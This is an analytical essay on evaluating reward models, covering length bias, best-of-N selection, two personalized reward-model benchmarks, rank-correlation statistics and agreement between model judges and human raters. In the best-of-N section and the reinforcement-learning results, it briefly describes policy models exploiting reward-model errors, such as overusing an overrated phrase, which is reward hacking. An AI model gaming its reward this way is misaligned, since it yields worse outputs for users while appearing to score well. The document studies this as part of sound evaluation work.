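A developer can check whether a reward model relies on length by splitting the test pairs according to whether the preferred response is the longer one. For example, a model that scores 80% overall might score 95% on pairs where the longer response is better but only 55% on the rest, which is close to chance. Balancing the lengths of the training responses, as Franzone and colleagues did, may reduce this reliance, but the check should use test pairs that nobody has rewritten.

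The direction of a shortcut can change between datasets. In Le and colleagues' data, the preferred response is longer in 59% of Anthropic Helpful pairs but only 34% of RAIL pairs. A model that learned from the Helpful data to favor longer responses would do worse than chance on RAIL.

Scoring a response before and after an edit is a stricter check because the developer knows exactly what changed. Adding a paragraph that repeats earlier points should not raise a legal memo's score, and removing the filing deadline should lower it. Rewording a response without changing its meaning should have little effect on its score. A few dozen edits of each kind are enough to expose a strong bias.

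### The effect on a policy model

A reward model can be accurate on test pairs and still select poor drafts, because picking the highest score favors drafts the model overrates. Suppose it greatly overrates one draft in 100, perhaps because of an unusual phrase. Only about 2% of test pairs contain such a draft, so accuracy hardly changes. But best-of-64 sampling returns one whenever it appears among the 64 drafts, which happens for 47% of prompts. Reinforcement learning can make this worse by training the policy model to use the phrase more often.

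*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2024) found only a weak positive correlation between reward model accuracy and policy performance in a synthetic setting. Reward models with similar accuracy led to policies of quite different quality. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) had already shown one reason, which is that reward models that agree on ordinary test data often disagree about the outputs of a policy model optimized against one of them. A developer can use this disagreement by training two reward models from different random starting points, letting one select drafts, and having an expert read those that the other scores much lower.

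Later results for best-of-N sampling are more encouraging. *RewardBench 2* compared the benchmark accuracy of 113 reward models with their results in use and found that accuracy strongly predicted best-of-N performance. In Huang and colleagues' legal tests, the ranking of ten judges on pairs was almost the same as their ranking in best-of-4 selection, with a correlation of 0.98. Reinforcement learning results are harder to predict. In *RewardBench 2*, they also depended on whether the reward model and policy model came from the same family. The spread of the scores matters too, because a policy model learns little from a reward model that gives every draft nearly the same score, even if it ranks the drafts correctly.

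Generative reward models can pick the right response for a bad reason. *R-Align* (2026) found that the accuracy of their verdicts only weakly predicted how well policy models trained with these reward models performed. A measure that also included reasoning quality predicted performance much better, with a correlation of 0.95 on HelpSteer3. A developer training a policy model with a generative reward model should therefore have an expert read a sample of its explanations, including those that led to correct verdicts.

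The experiment can be done with fairly few resources. The policy model generates eight drafts for each of several hundred new prompts, and the general and customized reward models each select one. Domain experts then compare the two drafts without knowing which reward model selected each. They can skip prompts where both models selected the same draft, but those prompts should count as ties in the final report. Reinforcement learning is worth trying only if the experts prefer the customized model's selections overall.

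### Two benchmarks for personalized reward models

Personalized reward models are harder to test, because the right answer depends on the person. Two benchmarks with confusingly similar names handle this differently:

| | PersonalRewardBench | Personalized RewardBench |
|---|---|---|
| Introduced by | Ryan and colleagues | Ma and colleagues |
| People | 854 | 2,830 |
| Pairs | 18,043 | 2,830 |
| Basis for the label | The person's own choice or rating | Criteria drawn from the person's stated needs |
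| Earlier comparisons by the same person | Yes | No |
| Author of the responses | Many language models | Gemini 3 Flash |

Ryan and colleagues tested their personas on PersonalRewardBench, a filtered dataset that records what people preferred but not why. Only about 1% of Chatbot Arena's 13,383 users remained after the filtering, with a median of seven pairs each. PRISM participants had rated several responses at once, so the researchers formed every possible pair from each set of ratings and dropped those with nearly equal ratings. Because pairs formed this way share responses, the 16,705 pairs from PRISM contain less information than the same number of independent pairs would.

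Filtering for pairs that divided prompted judges also pushes those judges' accuracy toward 50%, which may explain part of the trained reward models' large lead over them. Among the trained models, a pooled model scored 62% to 71%, while VPL, PAL and a third personalized method scored 54% to 61%. This comparison is uneven too, because the pooled model trained on the unfiltered data, while the personalized methods needed people who had each made several comparisons.

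Personalized RewardBench removes the uncertainty about why a response is better. Its questions come from LaMP-QA, a dataset in which each question has about five criteria reflecting what the person who asked it wanted covered. Ma and colleagues had Gemini 3 Flash write one response that met the criteria and one that deliberately avoided them. Five annotators divided up the responses and rated each from 1 to 5. The researchers had unsatisfactory responses rewritten over two rounds. Averaged over the three subject areas, the ratings were:

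| Quality | Chosen | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality and correctness | 4.97 | 4.65 |
| Relevance and following instructions | 4.98 | 4.55 |
| Helpfulness and harmlessness | 4.94 | 4.41 |
| Meeting the person's criteria | 4.89 | 1.46 |

The chosen and rejected responses differ by far the most in how well they meet the person's criteria, but the rejected responses are also slightly worse in general. A reward model can therefore pick some of the right responses without any information about the person.

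That is how Ma and colleagues ran their main test. They gave the reward models the question and the two responses but no information about the person:

| Reward model | Arts and entertainment | Lifestyle and personal development | Society and culture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 72.4% | 75.9% | 75.5% |
| InternLM2-7B | 66.0% | 71.7% | 75.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 67.3% | 70.7% | 73.6% |
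| GPT-5.1 | 65.5% | 70.9% | 66.8% |
| VPL | 58.3% | 67.3% | 67.0% |
| PAL | 48.8% | 49.3% | 51.5% |

These scores show how often personal criteria overlap with good advice for anyone. In one example, a person asking about a problem at work wants the answer to cover communication with a supervisor, which most readers would also consider sensible. Gemini leads because it is better at recognizing such advice, and perhaps at judging its own writing, not because it is better at personalization. A model that predicted only general preferences, even perfectly, would still get some pairs wrong.

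The five reward models fine-tuned for the comparison, including VPL and PAL, scored between 49% and 68%. Their low scores say little about whether personalization works, for several reasons:

- **Other training data.** They learned from Chatbot Arena comparisons, while the test pairs are long answers to LaMP-QA questions. None of them trained on pairs from the benchmark's own source.
- **No earlier comparisons.** Each person in the benchmark has one question. Methods such as VPL and PAL normally estimate a person's taste from several labeled pairs, so Ma and colleagues had to alter them. For PAL, they replaced each person's learned weights with a small network that guesses the weights from five past posts.
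- **No profile in the main results.** The published range comes from runs without the person's history. Including it helped the 8B models slightly, as described earlier, but the best score was still only 70.5%.
- **A weak base.** An ordinary pairwise reward model built on Llama-3.1-8B scored 58% to 61%, while the same method with the smaller Llama-3.2-3B scored 69% to 71%. The choice of base mattered more than most differences between methods.

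Ma and colleagues checked for stylistic shortcuts. Simple classifiers that saw only common function words, or only features such as length and punctuation, picked the right response 61% to 65% of the time. The researchers take this as evidence that style alone isn't enough, but several reward models score in the same range. The classifiers had an advantage, since they were trained on pairs from the benchmark. The rewording test is more convincing, because the accuracy of six reward models changed by at most 2.1 points after another model paraphrased every response. However, the starting accuracies in that test don't match the main results. One Skywork model averages 62.0% before paraphrasing and 68.5% in the main table, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

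### Whether the personalized benchmark predicts results

Ma and colleagues conclude that accuracy on their benchmark is a "faithful predictor" of how a reward model will steer a policy. To test this, they used six scalar reward models to guide Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a very small policy model. Each reward model picked the best of 16 responses, and in a separate experiment served as the reward for reinforcement learning. A larger Qwen model then scored the results against each person's true criteria, from 0 to 1. Ranks are in brackets:

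| Reward model | Benchmark accuracy | Best of 16 | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2-7B | 70.9% (1) | 0.226 (1) | 0.333 (1) |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 68.5% (2) | 0.187 (5) | 0.142 (4) |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.2-1B | 66.9% (3) | 0.190 (3) | 0.165 (3) |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.2-3B | 66.8% (4) | 0.190 (4) | 0.093 (5) |
| InternLM2-20B | 65.9% (5) | 0.179 (6) | 0.077 (6) |
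| InternLM2-1.8B | 54.4% (6) | 0.219 (2) | 0.329 (2) |

Spearman's correlation measures how well two rankings agree:

correlation = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n × (n² − 1))

Here d is the difference between a model's two ranks and n is the number of models. The squared differences add up to 26 for best-of-16 and 22 for reinforcement learning, which gives correlations of 0.26 and 0.37. A random ranking of the six models would do at least that well about one time in three for best-of-16 and one time in four for reinforcement learning. With only six models, a correlation has to reach 0.83 before chance becomes an unlikely explanation.

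The result therefore doesn't support the claim. InternLM2-1.8B came last on the benchmark, with a score close to chance, but second in both experiments, so a developer who relied on the benchmark would have rejected one of the two best models. Without InternLM2-1.8B, the correlations would be 0.70 and 0.90. There is no good reason to exclude it, but the correlations depend heavily on this one model.

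Ma and colleagues also report a score of 0.92 to 0.93 on NDCG, which gives most of its weight to the top of a ranking. This is much weaker evidence than it sounds, because with their formula and six models, any ranking that puts the best model first scores at least 0.90, and a random ranking does that one time in six. They also argue that their rankings are reliable because each accuracy comes from around a thousand pairs per subject. That makes the accuracies fairly precise, but the correlation is still computed from only six reward models.

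The experiments were also far from normal use. The best-of-16 responses scored around 0.2, while the benchmark's rejected responses averaged 0.39, apparently on the same scale, so the reward models were choosing among drafts much worse than anything in the benchmark. For reinforcement learning, Ma and colleagues turned off the penalty for moving away from the original policy model. Two of the six trained policies scored below the untrained model's 0.136, as expected if they had learned to exploit the reward model's errors.

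Ma and colleagues found even lower correlations for PersonalRewardBench, between 0.03 and 0.14, but six reward models are too few for that difference to show which benchmark is the better predictor. Their experiments also used the questions and criteria from Personalized RewardBench, which favors that benchmark. A fairer comparison would use more reward models and test questions from neither benchmark. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025), for example, used 20 reward models in a similar best-of-16 experiment. With that many, a correlation of about 0.4 or more would be unlikely to arise by chance.

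### Agreement with human ratings

Ma and colleagues used a language model to judge personalized answers, and it matched the human ratings on the benchmark pairs 97.5% of the time. Those pairs were easy because one response in each was written to ignore the criteria. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (Zhang, Liu and August, 2026) tested a more realistic case, comparing personalized answers with ordinary good ones.

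The researchers extracted facts and preferences about each user from real conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Three paid annotators decided which of these were relevant to a new prompt. Five language models then each wrote one response with that information and one without it. For 80 such pairs, the same annotators rated which response they preferred in light of each relevant fact, on a scale where 3 is neutral and 5 strongly favors the personalized response. This gave 1,101 ratings.

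The annotators considered 54.6% of the personalized responses no better than the generic ones. The annotators' average rating was 3.18, while the averages of the five language models acting as judges ranged from 3.41 to 4.02. The correlations between the judges' ratings and the human ratings ranged from 0.11 to 0.38. Llama-3.3-70B, the judge with the highest correlation, also overrated personalization the most.

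Zhang and colleagues then trained three small reward models on the human ratings. The models reached correlations of only about 0.3, close to the 0.325 correlation between individual annotators. But they had considerable room to improve, assuming they were tested against the average of three annotators' ratings, as the judges were. Averaging removes some of the noise in individual ratings, so another annotator should correlate with the average at about 0.44, and a perfect predictor of the shared opinion at about 0.77.

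The study can't show how much better the reward models could become. They had only 367 averaged ratings to learn from, all based on 80 pairs. Even if all 80 pairs had been available for testing, a correlation of 0.3 would be compatible with true values from about 0.1 to 0.5. The largest reward model had about 1.5 billion parameters, so a larger one with more data might do better.

A developer can also check whether the reward model favors responses just for mentioning a fact about the user. The test is to add a phrase such as "Given your interest in machine learning" to a generic answer and see whether the score rises. Several open-weight judges gave higher ratings to responses with such mentions, although the mentions changed human ratings by only 0.03 points. Claude Sonnet 4.6 made the opposite mistake and rated these responses 0.39 points lower.

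The annotators were also judging on behalf of strangers. Someone who has asked ten questions about Python may be a programmer or may be helping a child with homework, and only that person knows which answer is useful. The most direct test is therefore to show people pairs of answers to their own new questions, one picked by their personalized reward model and one by the shared model. In some pairs, a reward model fitted to somebody else should replace the personalized one, to check that any improvement is personal. With 400 comparisons, the margin of error is about five percentage points, or more if each person makes many of them, so a 55% preference for the personalized answers would be hard to distinguish from chance.
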